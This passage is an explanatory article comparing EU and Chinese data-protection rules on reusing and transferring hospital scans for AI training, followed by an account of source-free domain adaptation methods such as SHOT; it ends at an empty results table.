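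The GDPR does not define scientific research, but Recital 159 gives the term a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The Council of the EU now wants a definition. Under its April note, research would have to be autonomous and independent, use a systematic method, contribute to knowledge and the public interest, and produce results that others can verify. In IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*, a joint letter to the Council, business associations object that this definition is narrower than the Commission's and moves the mention of commercial interests into the preamble.

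Hospital A's radiologists would probably be doing research if they trained a classifier, tested it and published the results. Hospital B's routine use of it would be patient care. Adapting the classifier falls between the two. Even if the computation is identical, adaptation is research if the hospitals are studying how well it works, and product support if a company is setting up the classifier for a customer.

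The GDPR therefore makes reuse easiest for many of the researchers who say that regulation puts source data out of reach. They still need ethics approval and a national law that covers their project, and a hospital can refuse them anyway. But the purpose rules restrict companies and hospitals more when they want to use the resulting methods in ordinary work.

### Reuse under Chinese law

If the roles were reversed and hospital B in Shanghai had trained the classifier on its own patients' scans, it would need a legal ground under Article 13 of the PIPL to handle that personal information. Apart from consent, the grounds include contracts, staff management, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting and information that is already public, but there is no general ground for legitimate interests or research. Hospital B would therefore need consent unless another law or administrative regulation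 covered its project.

Hospital B would also need patients' consent to training. Article 14 of the PIPL requires a handler to obtain consent again when the purpose, the method of handling or the type of information changes. A patient who agreed to a scan for diagnosis has not agreed to its use in training, and the PIPL has no five-factor test by which hospital B could argue that the two purposes are close enough. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information such as scans, so a general clause in the admission form is not enough.

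The consent requirement is mostly paperwork for new patients, because hospital B can ask at the start for consent to both training and later adaptation. For an archive of old scans, it is close to a ban. Chinese law lacks the GDPR's legitimate-interest ground, but this matters less for hospitals, because Article 9 of the GDPR already stops European hospitals from relying on that ground alone. It matters more for data such as street video or customers' photographs, which a European company can often reuse without consent.

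The PIPL's storage rules can also produce a source-free situation. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest period that the purpose requires, and Article 47 requires deletion once the handler has achieved the purpose. If a legal retention period is still running, the handler may only store and protect the information. Hospital B could then have the scans on its servers but be unable to train on them without a new legal ground.

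The DSL adds little. Its Article 32 requires organisations to collect data by lawful and proper means, and to keep to any purpose and scope that other laws or administrative regulations set. For patients' scans, the PIPL sets those limits. For Wu and colleagues' bearing signals, there are usually none, so a factory that recorded vibrations for maintenance can train a classifier on them without checking whether the new purpose matches the original one.

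### The EU's proposed rule on AI training

The EU may make it easier to reuse personal data for AI. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a new Article 88c that named legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI and gave people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB and the EDPS supported the idea in February 2026 on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

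The first Council draft kept the article. In March, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that the article risked creating a presumption that large-scale reuse was acceptable. Latvia objected that rules for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

In April the Council dropped the article on legitimate interest for AI. According to the accompanying note, data-protection authorities already accepted legitimate interest for AI, so the article added no legal certainty, and the unconditional right to object could be hard to apply to AI systems. Agence Europe reported the decision in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, a headline that remained accurate for about six months. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)*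 (2026) added that special wording for AI might prejudge the balancing test in individual cases. The Council put a shorter statement in the preamble instead.

This did not satisfy the associations behind the joint letter, who wrote that a recital leaves national authorities free to interpret the law differently, and that small firms and start-ups in Central and Eastern Europe face long, costly and uncertain assessments. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also criticized the reform because much of it had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

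The member states remained divided. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data, while Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes to the GDPR. Germany delayed a vote around the end of September by proposing to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the regulation.

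The Council's position of 21 October brought the AI rule back as Article 88bis. As Cornelißen describes it, organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal basis. People could object under the existing Article 21, which is weaker than the Commission's version because they must give reasons relating to their own situation and the organisation can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

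The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, reads the text very differently. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and that companies could use decades of stored data almost without limit, which it calls "digital expropriation". It also points out that the safeguards in the new article already apply to all processing, so the article adds none.

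The Council argued in April that such a rule changes nothing, while noyb argues that it removes nearly every limit. They disagree about how much the new article would settle. If it only confirms that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, it covers the first of the EDPB's three conditions, and a company must still show necessity and weigh people's rights. If courts read it as a presumption that the company's interest prevails, noyb's prediction is much closer to being right. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, and the June recital expressly excluded cases where people's rights override the interest. But courts tend to assume that lawmakers add an article for a reason, so the risk noyb describes is real.

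Some compliance officers share the unease. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents would have to apply the rule.

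Ströbele Romero reports that the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Parliament's position is due in February 2027. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

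Even in the Council's version, the reform would do little for hospital A. The new exception for health data covers only data that enter a training set incidentally. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the June draft, expressly excluded sensitive data that the purpose requires, such as the chest scans needed to train a chest-scan classifier. Hospital A would still need explicit consent or a research law, and if it is a public authority, it could not rely on legitimate interest for its tasks anyway.

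The change would matter more to a company with an archive of street video recorded for another purpose, such as mapping. It can already argue for legitimate interest under the EDPB's opinion, but it would have less reason to fear that a national authority would reject the argument outright, and so less legal reason to avoid reusing its source data. It would still have to consider whether the new use is compatible with the old one, limit the video to what it needs and delete it on time, because the June draft left the GDPR's other provisions unaffected.

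## Sending data to another organisation or country

Even if hospital A may reuse its scans to adapt the classifier, conventional adaptation still needs the German and Chinese scans on one computer. Either hospital A sends its scans to Shanghai, or hospital B sends its scans to Germany. European law governs the first transfer and Chinese law the second, and the two systems let different people decide whether the transfer may go ahead.

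### A recipient inside the EU

If hospital B were in Vienna, sending it the scans would be a disclosure from one controller to another, which the GDPR treats as processing. Each hospital would need its own legal basis under Article 6 and its own exception for health data under Article 9, and hospital A would have to tell patients who was receiving their scans. No additional transfer rule would apply, because Article 1(3) does not allow data protection to be used as a reason to restrict the movement of personal data within the Union.

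German law could still stop hospital A from sending the data. The Health Data Use Act restricts passing on patient data, and doctors who break medical confidentiality commit a crime. Both rules apply even if the recipient is a hospital in the same city. Much of the obstacle that source-free papers describe therefore doesn't depend on data crossing a border.

### Adequacy decisions, standard clauses and exceptions

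When hospital B is in Shanghai, Chapter V of the GDPR also applies. Under Article 44, personal data may leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if the sender meets the chapter's conditions. The conditions also cover any later transfer from the recipient to someone else.

The simplest condition to meet is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately. Organisations can then send data there much as they would within the EU. In May 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) listed decisions covering fifteen countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has no such decision. If the two hospitals pooled their scans at a laboratory in Seoul to get round this, hospital A could rely on the decision for South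 Korea. But the data would still move on to China if hospital B's staff opened the German scans from Shanghai.

Without an adequacy decision, hospital A needs "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46. *Legal Frameworks for Corporate Data Transfers between China and Europe* (Tikk, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including binding rules within a corporate group, approved codes of conduct and certification. Two unrelated hospitals would normally use standard contractual clauses, a contract whose text the Commission has fixed. Hospital B would promise to use the scans only for the agreed purpose, keep them secure, report demands for them from Chinese authorities and answer to hospital A's data-protection authority. Patients could enforce many of these promises themselves. Hospital A would not need a regulator's approval to use the clauses.

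Article 49 allows transfers without either of these in a few situations. One is when the person explicitly consents after learning of the risks. Others cover a contract with the person, important public interests, legal claims and emergencies in which the person cannot consent. As a last resort, a controller can rely on its own compelling interests, but only for a transfer that is not repeated and concerns few people, and it must report the transfer to the regulator. Only consent fits the training of a classifier at all well, and hospital A would again have to write to thousands of former patients to get it.

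### What Schrems II added

Until 2020, many organisations treated signing standard contractual clauses as enough to transfer data abroad. On 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice ruled in Schrems II (C-311/18) that this was not always enough. Max Schrems, the campaigner behind noyb, had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Court annulled the Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for participating American companies, because it found that US surveillance law went further than strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective legal remedy.

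The Court upheld the standard clauses on the condition that the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. This condition matters a great deal for transfers to China. The clauses bind only the parties who sign them, so the recipient's government can still demand the data. The sender must therefore examine the destination country's law and practice to establish that the protection meets this standard, which lawyers call a transfer impact assessment. If the protection falls short, the sender can add supplementary measures, and if those are not enough, it must not send the data.

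Supplementary measures have to protect data from a state, which much ordinary security cannot do. In recommendations that followed the ruling, the EDPB accepted coded data if only the sender holds the list linking codes to people and the foreign authorities could not identify anyone by combining the data with what they already have. It found no effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs readable personal data and the authorities in its country have excessive powers. Encryption protects scans on their way to Shanghai, but hospital B has to decrypt them for training, and anyone who can order it to hand over its files can then get the readable scans.

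### The TikTok decision

The Irish regulator applied this test to China in the TikTok case. TikTok kept European users' data on servers in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia, but staff in China at its parent group, ByteDance, used the data for content moderation, customer support, research and other core functions. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the decision, explains that this remote access counted as a transfer. A hospital therefore cannot avoid Chapter V by keeping its scans on a German server and letting colleagues in Shanghai log in.

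TikTok had signed standard clauses and prepared its assessments with a leading Chinese law firm. In the assessments, it conceded that Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence diverge from EU standards. But it argued that these laws did not apply to data that people in China only viewed remotely, so Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand it.

The regulator answered that the data were temporarily in China whenever staff there worked on them, and that TikTok had not dealt with the risk of access during that time. Since TikTok had assumed that the Chinese laws did not apply, it had not examined them in enough detail to know which safeguards it needed. Its encryption and other measures were designed to keep out intruders and would not prevent access that Chinese law permitted. TikTok also could not use the exceptions in Article 49, because its transfers were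 systematic and continuous.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* summarises the regulator's decision of 30 April 2025, which found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. The regulator fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users about them properly, because its 2021 privacy policy did not name China or mention the remote access. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply within six months. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry.

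The ruling does not ban sending personal data to China. The regulator faulted TikTok's proof of adequate protection, and another sender might provide better proof. But the burden of proof is heavy, and the Irish High Court confirmed it on 3 June 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the court rejected TikTok's argument that a sender need only satisfy itself that protection is adequate. A regulator may check the sender's assessment and find an infringement because of a gap in it, without having to study the foreign law independently.

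TikTok did win on the remedy. The court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why the pseudonymisation and other privacy measures in Project Clover, TikTok's €12 billion data-security programme, did not justify a different order. The court set aside the corrective orders and sent the question back to the regulator.

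The suspension of TikTok's data transfers to China has never taken effect. RTÉ reported that the High Court put it on hold in November 2025 and that the Supreme Court left the hold in place in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the transfers can continue while the regulator reconsiders, and that the €530 million fine stands. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the court upheld the power to fine in early June but left the amount for a further judgment, which followed on 30 June.

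Companies may take much longer to pay Irish data-protection fines, which become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in such fines by September 2026.

### Would hospital A pass the test?

Hospital A has a better case than TikTok in several respects. It would send one dataset once, with codes in place of names, and keep the list linking codes to names in Germany. Chest scans contain no messages, locations or payments. Chinese authorities would rarely have another scan of the same German patient for comparison, so the EDPB's solution for coded data could well apply.

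*Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*, an overview by another law firm, Freshfields, supports this view. In the firm's experience, regulators can still accept standard clauses with a well-documented assessment, especially where the risk of government access is minimal and the technical protection is strong. Freshfields also expects *EDPS v SRB* to ease the demand for extra safeguards. If coded scans are not personal data for hospital B, those safeguards have less to protect. But the scans remain personal data for hospital A, which sends them, and the Court did not decide what that means for Chapter V, so a careful hospital would assume that the chapter applies.

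The hospital would still have to analyse Chinese law in detail, including the DSL. Article 35 of the DSL requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations and have completed what the law calls strict approval formalities. Under Article 48, an organisation that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. Source-free papers cite the DSL as a Chinese restriction on sharing data, but it is also one reason Europeans find it hard to share data with China.

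Freshfields reports that an expert group advising the Commission acknowledged that such assessments are "burdensome, costly and time-consuming". Hospital A would need specialist advice on a foreign legal system to adapt one classifier. It would also have to tell its patients that their data would go to China, because the High Court confirmed in the TikTok case that a general reference to foreign recipients is not enough.

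### The DSL on exports and foreign authorities

If hospital B sends its scans to Germany instead, Chinese export law applies. In the official English translation, Article 31, the DSL's main provision on exports, covers only important data. It refers operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks, to the Cybersecurity Law. The latest version, the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), requires them to keep personal information and important data in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. For everyone else, Article 31 leaves the rules to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, together with other departments.

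Article 46 of the Data Security Law sets the penalties for exporting important data in breach of these rules. The fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases it can reach 10 million yuan, and the authorities can also close the business or revoke its licence. The managers responsible can also be fined.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The rule covers all data, including ordinary machine records, and fines can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. Under the GDPR's milder Article 48, a foreign court order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement.

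Article 36 would seldom matter in daily work, because adapting a classifier does not involve a court, but it could matter if something went wrong. Suppose German scans leaked from hospital B, and hospital A's data-protection authority asked to see the files. Hospital B has promised in the standard clauses to cooperate with that authority, but if the authority counts as a foreign law-enforcement body, hospital B could not hand over the files without the Chinese government's approval. Hospital A would have to address this conflict in its transfer impact assessment.

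### Three routes for personal information

The DSL leaves personal information to the PIPL, which offers three main routes out of China under Article 38:

- **Security assessment.** The exporter applies through the provincial branch of the CAC, and the national regulator decides, with particular attention to national security. The exporter must wait for the decision. Under the 2022 rules this should take 45 working days from acceptance of the application, though the regulator can extend the period.
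- **Standard contract.** The exporter and the foreign recipient sign a text fixed by the regulator, and the exporter files it with the provincial authority along with its own impact assessment. Tikk and colleagues describe this as the route that companies exchanging data between China and Europe use most.
- **Certification.** An approved body certifies the export. In October 2025 the CAC published its first list of thirteen such bodies, ten of them in Beijing. China and the EU do not recognise each other's certificates.

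The route depends on how many people's information an organisation has exported since 1 January of the current year. The Cyberspace Administration of China set the current limits in its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), in force since 22 March 2024.

| Data going abroad | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive personal information, fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
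| Non-sensitive personal information, 100,000 to fewer than 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information, 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information, fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information, 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
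| Any personal information or important data from an operator of critical information infrastructure | Security assessment |

Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) puts the upper limits at "over" 10,000 and "over" 1 million people, but the Chinese text, which the Japanese bank SMBC reprinted for its clients, uses 以上 ("or more"). A hospital that exports the scans of exactly 10,000 patients therefore needs an assessment.

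Hospital B's scans are medical and therefore sensitive, and the exemption for small exports excludes sensitive information. Exporting the scans of even fifty patients would require a standard contract or certification. Hospital B can choose how many scans to send, and a few thousand unlabelled ones would stay below the limit for an assessment. The 2023 rules on standard contracts forbid it from dividing a larger archive into instalments to stay under the limit. If the authorities have designated it an operator of critical information infrastructure, which is possible for a large hospital, even a small batch needs an assessment.

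Under Article 10 of the Provisions, the PIPL's other duties still apply in addition to these procedures. Hospital B would have to tell patients who the German recipient is and what it will do with their scans, obtain their separate consent, and assess the impact on them. As with reuse, this is manageable for new patients but very difficult for an old archive.

Other exemptions are narrow. Article 3 of the Provisions covers academic cooperation, but only for data that contain neither personal information nor important data. Article 5 covers exports needed for a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking, and emergencies that threaten life or health. Article 4 lets an organisation return foreign personal information after processing it in China, provided nobody adds domestic personal information during the processing. Hospital B could therefore send hospital A's scans back without an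 export procedure if it kept them separate from its own, but conventional adaptation in Shanghai would not qualify because it uses both hospitals' scans in every training step.

Once the Chinese scans are in Germany, the GDPR covers what hospital A does with them, even though the patients live in China. Hospital A would need a legal basis and an exception for health data, and returning the scans would be a transfer to China. It could avoid this transfer by deleting the scans after adaptation and sending back only the classifier, provided the classifier does not itself contain personal data. The same rules apply to the black-box form of source-free adaptation if hospital A hosts the interface.

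### Negative lists

China has loosened these rules in its free-trade zones since 2024. Article 6 of the Provisions lets a zone draw up a "negative list" of data that still need one of the three procedures. Organisations in the zone can export all other data without these procedures. Tikk and colleagues count eight places that had published lists by December 2025 (Tianjin, Shanghai, Beijing, Hainan, Zhejiang, Guangxi, Jiangsu and Chongqing), covering more than twenty industries and scenarios.

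In April 2026, Shanghai became the first place in China to extend its list to the whole city. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) describes 109 data items in four sectors: reinsurance, international shipping, commercial trade and meteorology. The limits for listed data can be much higher than the national ones. For example, according to Freshfields, a Shanghai retailer exporting customer-loyalty data on between 1 and 10 million people needs only a standard contract, while the national rules would require a security assessment from 1 million.

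Hospital B is in the right city, but health care is not one of the four sectors covered. China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (late October 2026) says that the benefit of the lists depends on whether they cover the industry and whether the data are eligible. The national limits therefore probably apply to Hospital B. Shanghai's new rules could restrict it further, because they treat medical treatment records of more than 100,000 people as potentially important data. An archive of that size could fall under Article 31 of the DSL as well as the PIPL.

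The lists also cover industrial data. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 list includes supply-chain data on key car parts above a certain scale and data from the remote control of vehicles. Its drafters were concerned about attacks on connected cars and the exposure of an industry's suppliers. A vibration recording from one car's wheel bearing has little to do with either concern, but a database showing who supplies which bearings to every carmaker is much more relevant.

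### The Ctrip fine

In July 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, against the Shanghai business of Ctrip, a large travel agency. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine so far for breaking the export rules. The regulator said that Ctrip had not carried out the required security assessment and had exported personal information illegally, but not which data it exported, where they went or how many people they concerned.

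China Briefing infers some of this from the rules. Ctrip is large enough to exceed the limit of 1 million people in almost any year. Flight and hotel bookings are exempt when the traveller's contract requires the export, so at least some of the data probably went abroad for another purpose. The fine also suggests that the regulator regarded the breach as serious. Under the PIPL, the regulator normally starts with a warning and an order to correct the problem, and can fine a company that refuses up to 1 million yuan. Only serious cases carry larger fines, of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

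An earlier case is closer to hospital B's situation. Freshfields reports that in September 2025 regulators fined a multinational's Shanghai subsidiary for sending customer data to its French headquarters without an approved route or proper consent. The authorities discovered the breach while investigating a data leak. Both cases concern organisations that skipped the procedure, so they don't show how often the regulator rejects organisations that follow it. That rejection rate would show how restrictive the security assessment is.

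### The two systems compared

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Personal data leaving the European Economic Area, even for one person | Important data in any amount; personal information according to sensitivity and number of people |
| Who decides | The sender, after its own assessment, with the regulator checking later; the Commission, where it has recognised a country as adequate | The national regulator in advance for a security assessment; otherwise the parties, who sign and file a contract, or a certification body |
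| Non-personal data | Outside the GDPR; trade-secret law, the Data Act and rules on protected public-sector data can limit transfers | Free to leave unless the authorities class them as important data or as subject to export control |

Remote access from abroad counts as a transfer in both systems. A European sender can transfer data quickly but may learn years later that its assessment was inadequate, as TikTok did. A Chinese exporter that needs a security assessment has to wait for an official decision, which is then valid for three years.

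Machine data face far fewer obstacles. The bearing signals that Wu and colleagues use could go from Germany to Shanghai without falling under the GDPR's transfer rules. An exporter sending them from China need not treat them as important data unless the authorities have said that they are. The Chinese regulator confirms that the export rules cover only important data and personal information, in a question-and-answer document translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. Uncertainty about what might count as important can still delay exports that no rule forbids. European companies have had trouble exporting non-personal data from China, and the EU and China opened talks on the matter in 2024.

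### Transfers that come close to a ban

Most transfers of training data between the EU and China are therefore possible under certain conditions, which take money and time to meet. Claims that privacy law makes source data "inaccessible" are too strong as a general rule, though nearly right in a few cases.

Continuous access from China to data that readily identify people in Europe may breach the GDPR. Replacing names with codes does little to protect a collection of face photographs, because the face itself identifies the person and Chinese authorities may have other pictures to compare it with. If the sender's assessment finds that Chinese law does not give the protection EU law requires, and no additional measure can provide it, Schrems II requires the sender to stop the transfer. The exceptions in Article 49 cannot be used for transfers that continue for years.

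German hospital archives are another, whatever the recipient's country, unless patients consent or a research law allows the disclosure.

In China, large collections that the state considers sensitive are the hardest to export. Street video with faces or number plates is important data, so a carmaker that wants to adapt a driving model abroad needs the regulator's permission to export it. The rules for core data are stricter still. Large hospital archives may need a security assessment, both because of the number of patients and because they may count as important data. A 2014 health ministry measure also prohibits medical institutions from storing population health information on servers abroad. The 2024 Provisions list two earlier export rules that they override, but this measure is not on the list. A cautious hospital in Shanghai might therefore refuse to send even a few thousand scans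 to Germany, although the CAC's rules would allow the export under a standard contract.

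## How a model is adapted without its training data

Sending the classifier instead of the scans helps only if hospital B can adapt it well without them, which is the third premise. SHOT, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2020, best illustrates how this works because later researchers routinely compare their own methods with it. The name stands for Source Hypothesis Transfer, where "hypothesis" is an older word for a trained classifier.

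### Training the classifier and passing it on

SHOT divides a neural network into two parts. The feature extractor, g, turns a scan x into a list of numbers called features (256 of them in the experiments on everyday objects). The classifier, h, turns the features into a probability for each class. The whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)).

Hospital A trains both parts on its labelled scans in the usual way, with one change called label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. Label smoothing replaces these goals with

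q'_k = (1 − α) q_k + α / K

where q_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other, K is the number of classes and α is 0.1. With two classes, the goals become 0.95 and 0.05. Smoothing encourages scans of the same class to form tight, evenly separated clusters of features, which makes the later steps easier.

Once the model is in Shanghai, hospital B freezes the classifier h and trains only g on its own scans. It does this because h contains what remains of the information about where the features of healthy and diseased German patients lay. If hospital B can train g to place its own patients' features in the same regions, h will classify them correctly.

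Hospital B has no German features to compare with its own, so it cannot align the two sets directly. Liang and colleagues instead consider what the model's predictions would look like without domain shift. Each prediction would be confident, and the predictions would not all be the same.

### The information-maximisation loss

These two properties become two terms of a loss:

L_ent = − average over scans of Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x)

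L_div = Σ_k m_k log m_k

Here p_k(x) is the probability the model gives class k for scan x, and m_k is the average of p_k(x) over all of hospital B's scans. L_ent is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the predictions. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and with two classes it peaks at 0.69 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when both have a probability of 0.5. Reducing L_ent makes individual predictions more confident. L_div is the negative entropy of the average prediction, so reducing it spreads the predictions more evenly over the classes.

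The two terms therefore sum to the average entropy minus the entropy of the average. The negative of this sum is the mutual information between the scans and their predicted classes, hence the name "information maximisation". Training maximises the difference in the last column of this table.

| Probability of class one for four scans | Average entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | Difference |
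|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.035 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Suppose class one means "healthy" and the first row shows the classifier's predictions when it is first used in Shanghai. The entropies of the four predictions are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.61, which average 0.53. The average prediction is 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.56. All four probabilities are above 0.5, so the classifier labels every patient healthy, much as Kim and colleagues' tuberculosis detector did at new hospitals. In the second row, it confidently labels two patients healthy and two diseased, and the difference between the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy rises from 0.035 to 0.49.

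The second row does better than the other two only when the two terms are combined. If hospital B reduced L_ent alone, the third row would be the best possible result, since a classifier that calls every patient healthy with complete confidence has no entropy. If it reduced L_div alone, a classifier that gave every scan a probability of 0.5 would do as well as the one in the second row.

Liang and colleagues tested this on two standard image collections. Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and researchers adapt a model from each style to each of the others. VisDA has 12 kinds of objects, with 152,000 computer-generated images as the source data and 55,000 real photographs as the target data. On Office-Home, the unadapted model classified 60.2% of the target images correctly. Training with L_ent alone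 reduced accuracy to 55.5%, while training with both terms raised it to 70.5%. On VisDA, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 63.3% with L_ent alone and to 80.4% with both terms.

### Pseudo-labels from class centres

The information-maximisation loss depends on how the answers are distributed, not on whether they are correct. Predictions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 would also give a difference of 0.49, even though they would reverse every diagnosis in the table. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels, which are provisional labels that hospital B computes from its own scans.

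It starts by calculating a centre for each class:

c_k = Σ_x p_k(x) g(x) / Σ_x p_k(x)

The centre of class k is the average of all the scans' features, weighted by the probability that each scan belongs to class k. Each scan takes the label of the nearest centre. Hospital B then recalculates each centre as the unweighted average of the features of the scans with that label, and reassigns the labels. Liang and colleagues found that one round of this was enough, and they repeated the whole procedure after each pass through the target data.

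A small example shows how this can correct the classifier. SHOT measures distance by the angle between lists of features, so suppose that the features of the four scans in the table's first row point at 0, 10, 60 and 50 degrees. The classifier labels all four "healthy", but it is least sure about the third and fourth, which therefore count most towards the centre of the "diseased" class. The "diseased" centre is at about 42 degrees and the "healthy" centre at about 26. The third and fourth scans are nearer to the "diseased" centre, so their labels change to "diseased", while the other two stay "healthy". The recalculated centres are at 55 degrees for "diseased" and 5 for "healthy", and the labels no longer change.

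The full loss for the feature extractor adds an ordinary classification term, which treats the pseudo-label ŷ(x) as if it were true:

L(g) = L_ent + L_div − β × average over scans of log p_ŷ(x)

Liang and colleagues set β, the weight of the pseudo-label term, to 0.3 for object recognition. On Office-Home, pseudo-labels based on class centres raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.8%, while using the model's most probable class as the pseudo-label lowered it slightly, to 70.3%. On VisDA, both kinds of pseudo-label gave 82.9%.

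### Other ways to replace the source data

Yu and colleagues explain that one family of methods replaces the missing training data with artificial data and then proceeds as in conventional adaptation. A generator network can learn to make images that the trained model assigns to a chosen class, but generators need a lot of computation and do poorly when the data have a complex structure, which is a drawback for medical images. A method that needs less computation simulates features instead of images. It draws them from one bell-shaped distribution per class and uses the classifier's weights to place the centres. Other methods pick reliable examples from the target data to use in place of the training data.

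Another family of methods uses statistics that many networks already store. Batch normalisation layers subtract the average of each feature and divide by its spread, and the finished model keeps the averages and spreads from its training data. If hospital B's scanner produces brighter images, those stored values no longer suit the features. Some methods transform hospital B's images so that their statistics match the stored ones, while others recalculate the statistics from the new scans. TENT recalculates them and also tunes the layers' scaling and shifting parameters to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions. These methods are fast because they change little in the network, but they cannot correct differences beyond averages and spreads.

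A third approach relies on similarity among hospital B's own scans. Even if the classifier mislabels a scan, the scan's features are usually close to those of scans from other patients with the same condition. NRC, a method from 2021, trains the model to give similar predictions for a scan, its nearest neighbours and their neighbours, with more weight on pairs in which each scan is among the other's nearest neighbours. It does not use class centres, which helps if a disease takes several forms whose features do not cluster around a single point.

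Since 2024, the largest gains have come from adding a second trained model. CLIP, a public vision-language model trained on images with their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a truck". Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) alternate between two steps in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*. First, they keep CLIP's weights fixed and adjust only the vectors that represent the words in the phrases, until CLIP's predictions share as much information as possible with those of the model being adapted. Then they train that model on a combination of both sets of predictions, concentrating on ambiguous images that lie between clusters. The two models make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

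### Black-box adaptation

All these methods, except some of the last kind, require hospital B to have the model's parameters. In the black-box variant, it doesn't receive them. Liang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) study two versions of this variant in *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. When hospital B submits a scan, it receives the most probable class and its probability in the first version, and only the class in the second. Hospital A's classifier has just two classes, so the class and its probability reveal the whole prediction, and only the second version withholds any of it.

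Hospital B then trains its own model, which may have a different design. It submits each scan once and stores the answer. Since the answers contain mistakes, it averages them with pseudo-labels from class centres and gradually mixes in the new model's own predictions. It also applies the information-maximisation loss and trains the model on blends of two scans, so that the prediction for a blend matches the same blend of the two separate predictions. Finally, it trains the model on strongly altered copies of its scans, using the model's labels for lightly altered copies. On most datasets, it uses only labels with at least 95% confidence.

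On Office-Home, accuracy was 60.8% without adaptation, 72.5% after adaptation with labels and probabilities, and 71.6% with labels alone. SHOT reached 71.8% in 2020 with full access to the model. So on this benchmark, adaptation with the parameters hidden is about as accurate as adaptation with full access was roughly four years earlier.

### Accuracy on two benchmarks

The first three rows of the table come from Liang and colleagues (2020), who compared SHOT with conventional methods published between 2015 and 2019. The other rows come from *ProS2T* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which collects recent results for source-free methods. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over the classes for VisDA.

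| Method | Year | What the adapter starts from, besides target data | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
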